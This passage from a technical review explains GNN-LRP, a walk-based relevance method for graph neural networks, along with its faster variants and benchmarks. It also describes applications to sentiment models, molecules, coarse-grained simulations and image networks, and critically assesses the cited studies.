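The theoretical justification is the same as for BiLRP. It treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a roughly constant factor. Schnake and colleagues show that this depends on splitting relevance neuron by neuron. If a rule first adds up the neurons of node J and then applies γ, the result no longer has that form, and the argument cannot continue to the next layer down.

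In practice, nobody has to program the rule directly. The team rewrites each layer's forward pass so that its output stays the same but its gradient follows the LRP rule:

$$\begin{aligned} P &= Z\,W^{\wedge} \\ Q &= P \odot \left[\rho(ZW) \oslash P\right]_{\text{const}} \\ H &= Q \odot M_K + [Q]_{\text{const}} \odot (1 - M_K) \end{aligned}$$

Here ρ is the ReLU function, and ⊙ and ⊘ multiply and divide entry by entry. The software treats anything in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. In the second line, P cancels, so the output is the normal ReLU output, but the gradient runs through the adjusted weights. The mask $M_K$ is 1 for the neurons of the node that the walk visits at this layer and 0 for all others, so the gradient can only pass through that node. The walk's score is the gradient at its first node times that node's initial values. For BAB, the masks reduce the gradient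 at B from 4 to 1, so the score is 1 × 2 = 2. Leaving out the mask at one layer gives the sum of the scores over all nodes the walk could visit there.

Scoring each walk takes a separate forward and backward pass, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed to find the most relevant walks.

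Other architectures need different rules. Schnake and colleagues give them for spectral networks, which combine several versions of the connection matrix, and for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), whose combine step is itself a network of several layers. The open-source library DIG includes an implementation for GCNs and GINs, with a warning that the method depends heavily on the model. A flaw in its published code shows how easy it is to make mistakes when adapting the rules. Inside GIN layers, the code adds γ times the whole weight instead of γ times its positive part. This scales all contributions equally, so the shares are the same as with γ = 0, apart from the effect of biases.

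### Adding and removing nodes

Schnake and colleagues test explanations with node flipping, a version of pixel-flipping for graphs. They use each explanation to predict how much of the output a given set of nodes would produce alone. For methods that score nodes, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the nodes in the set, and for methods that score edges, it is the sum of the scores of the edges inside the set. For GNN-LRP, it is the subgraph relevance, which is the sum of the relevance scores of all walks that stay inside the set.

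The activation task starts from an empty graph and keeps adding the node that should raise the output most. The score is the average output along the way, so higher is better. The pruning task starts from the full graph and keeps removing the node that should matter least. Its score is the average change in output, so lower is better.

The comparison included two methods from other papers. The method of Pope and colleagues (2019) scores nodes through their initial values, using either Gradient × Input or LRP. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues (2019), learns a mask over the edges that preserves the prediction. The first three networks in the table below distinguish two kinds of random 20-node graph. Each cell gives the activation result, then the pruning result.

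| Network | Pope et al. (LRP) | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 2.29 / 2.55 | 1.86 / 2.20 | 2.72 / 1.93 | 2.65 / 2.10 | 0.75 / 3.39 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 3.60 / 3.20 | 3.23 / 3.22 | 3.92 / 2.85 | 3.81 / 3.05 | 1.39 / 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 1.39 / 2.78 | 0.87 / 2.58 | 2.29 / 2.22 | 1.30 / 2.61 | 0.04 / 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 / 21.16 | 19.95 / 20.72 | 20.05 / 20.12 | 20.23 / 20.37 | 15.27 / 22.89 |
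| SchNet, energy | 10.39 / 5.44 | 10.47 / 5.39 | 10.47 / 5.39 | 10.41 / 5.43 | 8.00 / 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole | 0.87 / 0.40 | 1.09 / 0.26 | 1.09 / 0.26 | 1.01 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 / 6.67 | 12.03 / 7.78 | 14.04 / 6.05 | – | 7.90 / 11.47 |

The paper's conclusion that GNN-LRP is "systematically the best method" in this benchmark is a little too strong. GNNExplainer leads on sentiment activation, 20.23 to 20.05. On molecular energy, the real methods all score between 10.39 and 10.47, and the tables have no error bars. For SchNet, a network that predicts properties of molecules, the layer structure forces γ = 0, which makes GNN-LRP identical to its own baseline. The two SchNet rows therefore support the use of walks but don't show whether LRP itself helps.

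The tests also include the method of Pope and colleagues with Gradient × Input, which uses neither walks nor LRP, so the effects of the two can be separated. On VGG-16, this baseline scored 9.46 for activation. Switching to walks raised the score to 12.03, switching to LRP raised it to 13.18, and doing both raised it to 14.04. On the synthetic GCN, doing both raised the score from 2.00 to 2.72, but walks without LRP lowered it to 1.86, so splitting a noisy attribution into smaller pieces does not necessarily help.

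The comparison is somewhat unfair to GNNExplainer. Its edge scores are mask values, not shares of the output, so there is no reason to expect their sum to predict a subgraph's output.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a weakness in GNNExplainer. The researchers trained a one-layer GNN to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the prediction, but gave scores of about zero to both opposing and irrelevant edges. Its masks were almost the same as those produced by marking every edge with a positive gradient (cosine similarity 0.998). GNN-LRP scores have a sign, so they can separate opposing from irrelevant evidence. Plain edge gradients can too, and in this test they recovered the correct answer.

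### Results from other groups

GNN-LRP did less well in a benchmark in the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020). The benchmark removed the 30% of each graph that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell, with a larger drop being better. GNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer on five of six datasets but lost to GNN-GI on all four that used real data. On film reviews the drop was 0.136 for GNN-LRP and 0.257 for GNN-GI. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, it was 0.086 for GNN-LRP, 0.305 for GNN-GI and 0.121 for removing a random part. GNN-LRP clearly beat GNN-GI on the two synthetic datasets, with a drop of 0.513 against 0.047 on one of them. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, came first on five of the six datasets.

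Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark belongs to the DIG project, whose code converts walk scores into edge scores before testing them, which discards the information about interactions. The code does the same for GNN-GI, so the conversion cannot explain why GNN-LRP lost to GNN-GI, its own baseline. The choice of γ might explain that loss, because DIG's code fixes γ at 2 in the first layer and 1 in the later ones for every model, without tuning.

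Neither set of tests checks the score of a single walk. Gui and colleagues point out that a walk cannot be removed by itself, because blocking a connection at one layer removes every walk that crosses it there. In the two-node example, blocking A to B in the first layer removes both ABA and ABB. Experiments can therefore confirm sums of walk scores, but how each sum is divided among its walks depends on the propagation rule.

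Gui and colleagues also object that GNN-LRP follows the Gradient × Input scheme, which they say fails the parameter randomisation test. That test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes, as it should. The objection applies directly to GNN-GI. It is weaker against GNN-LRP with a positive γ, which is no longer Gradient × Input, and they cite no separate result for that case.

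### Sentences, molecules and photographs

Schnake and colleagues used GNN-LRP to study three kinds of model. The sentiment GCN, which treats words as nodes and grammatical links as edges, was about 77% accurate on film reviews. The explanations showed that "didn't like" and "boring pictures" counted as negative and "the best movies" as positive. They also revealed faults. The model classified a sarcastic review as positive because local phrases such as "more entertained" dominated, and no relevant walk was long enough to connect the words that made the review sarcastic. In another review, the name Hugh Grant counted as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative.

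Averaging walk scores over the whole dataset revealed a third name, "Lewis", without the need to read individual explanations. It was among the three most positive one-word walks, along with "solidly" and "wonderfully". The most negative walks included "dead weight" and "no more". The paper reports no experiment that swaps one actor's name for another, which would have been an easy way to confirm the bias and measure its effect on predictions.

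SchNet receives the types of the atoms in a molecule and the distances between them. The team trained a three-layer version on 110,000 molecules and explained its energy predictions, with energy defined so that a high value means the molecule is hard to break apart. For paracetamol, most of the relevance was on walks that stayed on one atom or crossed one edge, usually a bond. This may be why the methods performed so similarly on energy in the node-flipping tests, since node and edge scores leave out little when long walks contribute little. Bonds in the aromatic ring and higher-order bonds, such as double bonds, contributed strongly, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Over 1,000 randomly chosen molecules, the average contribution of a bond rose with its order, which is consistent with chemistry because higher-order bonds take more energy to break. SchNet was not given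 bond types, so it must have inferred them, probably from distances, since higher-order bonds are shorter.

They also explained predictions of the dipole moment, which measures how far positive and negative charge are separated. SchNet outputs the length of a vector, and taking a length would add interactions to the function, so they explained the vector's component along its predicted direction, which has the same value. In paracetamol, the contributions changed gradually from one end to the other, in line with the molecule's positive and negative poles, and the pattern held on average over 1,000 molecules. This is weaker evidence than the bond result, because a dipole moment weights each charge by its position, so any accurate model should depend heavily on the ends.

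In the paracetamol explanation, walks across one edge marked the poles, while walks across three edges seemed to dampen those contributions. Node scores would not have shown this difference.

VGG-16 counts as a GNN if each position in the image is a node connected to its neighbours. It has too many walks to list, so the team recorded only where a walk enters and leaves each block of layers. They could also process distant positions together, which reduced the work to 49 backward passes per block. For a picture of a teapot, walks in block 4 converged on the handle, spout and knob, and those in block 5 on the centre of the pot.

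The dumbbell example follows up on *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), in which a network generated pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that perhaps none of the network's training images had shown a dumbbell without an arm. GNN-LRP shows where VGG-16 combines the two. Blocks 3 and 4 processed the arm and the dumbbell separately, and in block 5 the walks from both converged on a point near the wrist. A pixel heatmap could show that the arm matters, but not that the network combines it with the dumbbell, or at which depth. However, the evidence is a single photograph, and each arrow in the explanation points to the average position where walks leave the block, which may be a place where few of them end.

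## Faster algorithms for walks, and their use on molecules

A network with L layers can have up to M^(L+1) walks on a graph with M nodes, so four layers and 1,000 nodes can give 10¹⁵ walks. Most real graphs have fewer because many pairs of nodes are not connected, but scoring the walks one at a time still works only for small graphs and shallow networks.

Researchers from the same Berlin groups found two ways to avoid this problem. One adds up the scores of all the walks inside a set of nodes without listing the walks, and the other finds the walks with the highest scores.

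### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, start from the fact that a walk's relevance is a product. If a walk specifies a neuron as well as a node at each layer, its relevance is that of its top neuron multiplied by the share that each neuron on the walk passes down to the next. Each share depends only on the two neurons it connects.

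A walk's relevance has the same form as the probability of a path through a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Some algorithms for Markov chains only rearrange sums and products, so they also work for LRP shares, which can be negative and so are not probabilities.

The rearrangement needed here is ab + ac = a(b + c). Instead of multiplying out every walk and then adding, the algorithm adds at each layer before moving down:

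$$r^{(l,J)} = \sum_{K \in S} T^{\,l,J,K}\; r^{(l+1,K)}$$

S is the chosen set of nodes, $r^{(l,J)}$ lists the relevance that has reached each neuron of node J at layer l, and the matrix $T^{l,J,K}$ contains the shares of relevance that K's neurons pass down to J's. Without the sum, this is the GNN-LRP rule for a single walk. sGNN-LRP gives exactly the same subgraph relevance as adding up separate walks. In code, the mask that let the gradient through one node per layer now lets it through every node in S, so one backward pass is enough.

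For example, suppose the two-node graph has a third node C, with an initial value of 3 and connections to A, B and itself. Every node then holds 6 after the first layer and 18 after the second. To score the set {A, B}, the algorithm starts with the 18 at A and the 18 at B. Each passes a third of its relevance to every node in the layer below, so A, B and C receive 12 each, and the algorithm drops C's 12. In the next step down, A receives a sixth of the remaining 24, which is 4, and B receives two sixths, which is 8. The total is 12, which equals the sum of the relevance scores of the eight walks on A and B.

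The cost falls from the order of |S|^L to L|S|², where |S| is the number of nodes in the set. Xiong and colleagues timed both versions on sets of five nodes:

| Graphs | Network | Separate walks (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 25 nodes | GIN, 3 layers | 224 | 4.22 |
| Synthetic, 25 nodes | GIN, 5 layers | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| Synthetic, 25 nodes | GIN, 7 layers | 142,000 | 9.81 |
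| Molecules (Mutagenicity) | GIN, 3 layers | 4,280 | 26.68 |
| Sentences (Graph-SST2) | GCN, 3 layers | 316,000 | 29.94 |
| Reddit discussions | GIN, 5 layers | failed | 195.43 |

With seven layers, sGNN-LRP is about 14,000 times faster than GNN-LRP. On the Reddit graphs, which have 430 nodes on average, GNN-LRP either ran out of memory or took longer than the six-minute limit. Both methods give the same scores, so sGNN-LRP has the same strengths and faults as GNN-LRP.

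### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

Subgraph relevance ignores a walk that steps outside the set even once. That makes sense if the question is whether the set could produce the prediction alone. But a set may also matter because the rest of the graph would give a different prediction without it. The same paper therefore proposes a generalized subgraph relevance with a discount α between 0 and 1:

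$$R^S_\alpha = \sum_{W \text{ visits } S} \alpha^{\,n(W)}\, R_W$$

Here n(W) is the number of steps at which walk W is outside S. Walks that never visit S don't count. At α = 0, this is the original subgraph relevance.

In the two-node graph, the set {A} scores 1 at α = 0, because only AAA counts. At α = 0.5, it scores 4.25. At α = 1, every walk except BBB counts in full, so the score is the total relevance minus that of the walks that avoid A, or 12 − 2 = 10. Raising α thus moves the score from what the set contributes alone towards what would be missing without it. The discount adds little computation, since the mask only has to be α instead of 0 outside the set.

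The best α depended on the task. Each synthetic graph consists of a five-node pattern attached to a random graph. An α near 0 picked out the pattern best, as expected, because the random part carries no information about the class. On the molecules of the MUTAG dataset and on Graph-SST2, a larger α sometimes improved node-flipping results. With the best α for each method, sGNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer, a gradient heatmap and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. However, these α values were chosen using the test results, and the paper gives no procedure for choosing α in advance.

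### Finding the most relevant walks

Subgraph scores are useful only to someone who already has a subgraph in mind. To find the top walks directly, Xiong and colleagues in 2023 replaced the sums in the algorithm with maxima, as in the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through a Markov chain. At each layer, the new algorithm stores the best continuation towards the output for every neuron and discards the others. This never discards the best complete path, because from each neuron on that path, the rest of the path must be the best continuation.

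The argument fails if shares can be negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The exact version, EMP-neu, therefore searches for the walks with the largest absolute relevance and then removes those with negative relevance. On one synthetic graph, it found the top 100 walks in 3.4 seconds, while checking every walk took over three hours.

To find more than one walk, the algorithm groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first differ from the best walk, then finds the best in each group. The highest-scoring of these is the second-best walk overall, and repeating the procedure finds further walks.

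EMP-neu ranks walks through single neurons, which are hard to interpret. The relevance of a walk through nodes is a sum over many such neuron-level walks, and many small terms can outweigh one large term. The maximum can't be taken step by step through that sum, so for nodes the team uses an approximation called AMP-ave:

$$\hat{K}(J) = \arg\max_K \sum_{j,k} T_{jk}^{J,K}\, \mu_k^{K}$$

In this formula, $\mu_k^K$ is the relevance that has reached neuron k of node K along the best continuation found so far. For each node J, AMP-ave picks the node K that sends J the most relevance, summed over J's neurons.

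AMP-ave can choose the wrong node when J's neurons pass on their relevance differently. Suppose J has two neurons, K sends them relevance of 5 and 0, and another node K′ sends them 2 and 2. AMP-ave picks K, because 5 is more than 4. But if the next node down receives relevance only from J's second neuron, the walk through K has a relevance of 0 and the walk through K′ has a relevance of 2. The choice is always right if all of J's neurons divide their relevance in the same way, which is equivalent to replacing each neuron's shares with the average over J's neurons. In the networks tested, the cosine similarity between individual neurons' shares and that average was above 0.8 on average.

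AMP-ave is not guaranteed to be accurate. The team compared it with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets, and the results agreed well when γ was 0.2 or more but poorly when γ was 0. They consider that setting unimportant because people rarely use it on GNNs. But the original GNN-LRP study had to use γ = 0 for SchNet because of the model's layer structure, so these tests give little reason to trust AMP-ave on that kind of molecular model.

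### The infection test

The largest test simulated the spread of a disease through 1,000 people. At the start, 2% were infected, and at each of four time steps every carrier infected each neighbour with probability 0.6. The team trained a four-layer GCN on 80 such scenarios to predict who would be infected at the end. Its accuracy on 20 others was 82.5%, close to the 83.1% of a predictor that knew how the simulation worked.

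The simulation recorded who infected whom, so the correct chain of infection was known. AMP-ave's five most relevant walks identified this chain with a recall of 94.22%, close to that of the best possible detector. In one example, only three chains could have led to the person in question, and these were the top three walks. Two baselines that built chains from Integrated Gradients edge scores did clearly worse.

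Walks suit this test because the answer is a sequence of nodes. The test assumes that the network predicts infection by following the real chains, which is plausible given the network's near-optimal accuracy.

On these graphs, AMP-ave took 0.14 seconds to find the top walk, 1.2 seconds for the top 25 and 86 seconds for the top 1,000. Checking every walk would take over 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years.

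A list of top walks leaves out some of what full GNN-LRP shows. For the mutagenic molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine, the top ten walks highlighted an NH₂ group attached to a carbon ring, a known cause of mutations. But AMP-ave kept only walks with positive relevance, so it missed the carbon atoms that the full method marked as evidence against the prediction.

### Many-body terms in coarse-grained models

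Molecular simulations need the forces on the atoms at every time step. Traditional force fields calculate these forces from an energy formula with separate terms for bonds, angles and pairs of atoms, so a chemist can inspect each term. GNNs can be more accurate, but they return only a total energy and the forces that follow from it. Walk scores offer a way to recover separate terms. Physicists call a term that depends on two particles a 2-body term, and one that depends on three a 3-body term.

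In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) applied GNN-LRP to coarse-grained models, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to make simulations faster. The beads have to account for the effects of the missing atoms, so interactions among three or more beads become more important. They modelled liquid methane and liquid water with one bead per molecule, using two network designs, PaiNN and SO3Net, and added up the relevance of the walks on each pair and each triplet of beads. The networks output an energy, so negative relevance means an interaction stabilises the system.

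Most of the results matched known physics. The 2-body relevance rose steeply when two beads came very close, as expected, because molecules repel each other at short range. In water, it was negative near the usual distance between neighbouring molecules. It also faded to zero at long range, but this is weaker evidence because the networks contain a cutoff function that forces it to.

The 3-body relevance was close to zero in methane and much larger in water. Its strongest stabilising values in water occurred at angles of about 50 to 60 degrees, which is consistent with molecules sitting in the gaps of water's tetrahedral structure. The team also built models that contained only 2-body terms. The methane model reproduced the correct structure, but the water model got the angles wrong. This test is the best evidence in the study because it confirms, without LRP, that water needs 3-body terms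 and methane doesn't.

An earlier version, *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024), also separated the 3-body walks that stay on a bead for a step from those that keep moving. In water, the walks that keep moving were stabilising and favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees. Those that stay were mostly destabilising and probably corrected 2-body terms that were too strong. A single score per triplet would have mixed the two effects.

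The scores also revealed a fault in the PaiNN model of methane. In rare cases, beads only 3.15 Å (ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) apart had a stabilising 3-body score, although repulsion should dominate at that distance. The training data contained very few such arrangements, but SO3Net did not have the problem. The simulations looked normal, so the usual checks would have missed the fault.

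The third system was NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, each represented by one bead. In its folded state, the stabilising pairs matched the contacts that hold its helix and sheets together. A pair with one charged and one water-repelling amino acid was destabilising, and it is also repulsive in Martini3, an established coarse-grained force field. The team then replaced two amino acids that laboratory experiments had shown were important for stability. Changing the amino acid at position 30 to a bulkier type destabilised the whole helix in the model, along with some contacts that did not involve position 30.

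These networks use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so the relevance scores don't add up to the energy, and Bonneau and colleagues don't give them energy units. Only the signs and patterns of the scores, not their sizes, can be compared with physics. The team deliberately chose well-studied systems, so the results validate the method but don't reveal new physics.

### Interaction range and the stability of simulations

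Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, studied models that keep every atom. They define the importance of a walk as its absolute relevance divided by the sum of the absolute relevance of all walks. Three measures follow from this:

- The *interaction strength* of two atoms is the total importance of all walks that visit both.
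- The *interaction range* is the largest distance between any two atoms on the same walk, counting only walks at least 0.001 times as important as the top one.
- *Many-bodyness* is how much the strength varies between pairs of atoms at the same distance, in powers of ten. In a model with only 2-body terms, it would be zero for pairs that are not bonded.

Taking absolute values has a drawback. Two walks with relevance 10 and −10 cancel in the prediction, but both count as important.

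The team checked SchNet and PaiNN against four chemical principles. One is that a property of the whole molecule, such as the energy of its highest occupied electron orbital, should need a longer interaction range than a property that is roughly a sum over the molecule's parts, such as the total energy. On QM9, a standard set of small molecules, SchNet's range was 7.04 Å for the orbital energy and 4.14 Å for the total energy. PaiNN's ranges were 6.97 Å and 3.88 Å.

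Interaction strength also depended on the types of atom, as expected, but in different ways for the two networks. Among bonded atoms, nitrogen–nitrogen pairs had the strongest interactions in SchNet's energy predictions and the weakest in PaiNN's. At least one of these patterns must be a poor guide to the chemistry, but the study cannot establish which.

In the models, the strength of interactions fell exponentially with distance, violating the principle that it should fall according to a power law, such as 1/r⁶. Esders and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. Atoms exchange information directly only within a cutoff distance, and the number of walks between two atoms falls exponentially as they get further apart.

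The fourth principle, that neighbouring atoms should affect how strongly a pair interacts, held in all the models. Many-bodyness also helped explain why some simulations fail. The researchers trained five versions of PaiNN on a 42-atom peptide, each with more layers but a shorter cutoff than the last, and ran 30 simulations with each. A simulation failed if the energy left a plausible range, which usually meant an atom had broken away.

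| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Interaction range (Å) | Many-bodyness | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 8.55 | 0.70 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 5.57 | 0.54 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 4.03 | 0.80 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.57 | 1.70 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error, but the one-layer network failed 22 times and the two-layer network never did. The walk scores suggest that this is because interaction strength in the one-layer network stopped falling with distance at about 5 Å, which is chemically implausible. The suspected cause of the five-layer network's failures is that, at some distances, interaction strengths differed by a factor of more than 10,000 between equally distant pairs.

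A further experiment compared two three-layer networks that differed only in whether they had the usual function that fades interactions out towards the cutoff. Both had a cutoff of 15 Å, longer than the molecule. Their force errors were almost equal, at 0.163 with the function and 0.159 without it. However, the network with the function failed in only one of 30 simulations, compared with 24 for the network without it, whose interaction strength rose again at long distances.

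The paper concludes that models that deviate too far from physical principles produce unstable simulations. This fits the seven networks, but the evidence is limited. All five networks in the table break the power law, including the two that never failed. The explanations for the one-layer and five-layer networks also came after the failures were known, and each relies on a different measure. A stronger test would be to predict which networks in a new set will fail before running any simulations.

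### Scoring groups by removing nodes

The total relevance of a set of nodes includes the relevance of its smaller subsets. To isolate what a group contributes jointly, Xiong and colleagues subtract them. For the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms of a molecule, the joint term is

$$R^{CNO} - R^{CN} - R^{CO} - R^{NO} + R^{C} + R^{N} + R^{O}$$

The single-atom terms are added back because subtracting the pairs removes them twice. In the two-node graph, the joint term of A and B is 12 − 1 − 2 = 9. For one molecule that causes mutations, the largest joint terms involved carbon with nitrogen and nitrogen with oxygen. This agrees with experiments showing that an NO₂ group on a carbon ring can cause mutations.

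*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake and colleagues, 2024) uses such joint terms to score logical statements about the input. A statement's score is the sum of the joint terms of all groups for which the statement is true. In the two-node graph, "A and B" scores 9, and "A and not B" scores 1. Because statements can include the absence of a feature, a user can ask, for instance, how much a positive word contributes without a negation. The joint terms can come from GNN-LRP or from removing parts of the input.

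Shapley interactions are computed only by removing inputs. They extend Shapley values from single features to groups, and FIxLIP uses a related index for images and text. Computing them exactly normally requires running the model on every subset of the nodes. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik et al., 2025) shows that GNNs often need far fewer runs. In a network with L layers, a node's final vector depends only on nodes at most L steps away. If the readout is linear, nodes can interact only if they fall within the same L-step neighbourhood. The number of runs is then exponential in the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the whole graph, which helps most with sparse graphs and shallow networks.

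Sums of walk scores divide up the output that the network actually produced, while removal scores compare that output with what the network would produce for other inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from node A and −3 from node B. The sum is negative, so its ReLU output is 0. There is no relevance to share out, so every walk through the neuron scores 0. If B is removed, the output rises to 2. Removal gives A a score of 2 alone and the pair a joint score of −2. Someone who wants to know what would happen without B needs removal scores.

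Removing inputs can be misleading when the remaining inputs are unlike the training data. Bonneau and colleagues compared GNN-LRP with the traditional way of finding many-body terms, which calculates the energies of small groups of beads in isolation. Their networks were trained on bulk liquids, where no pair of molecules is alone, and the isolated groups gave noisy 2-body and 3-body terms. The traditional method still showed when many-body terms were needed, but it did not show that the two network designs had learned similar interactions or reveal the fault in the methane model.
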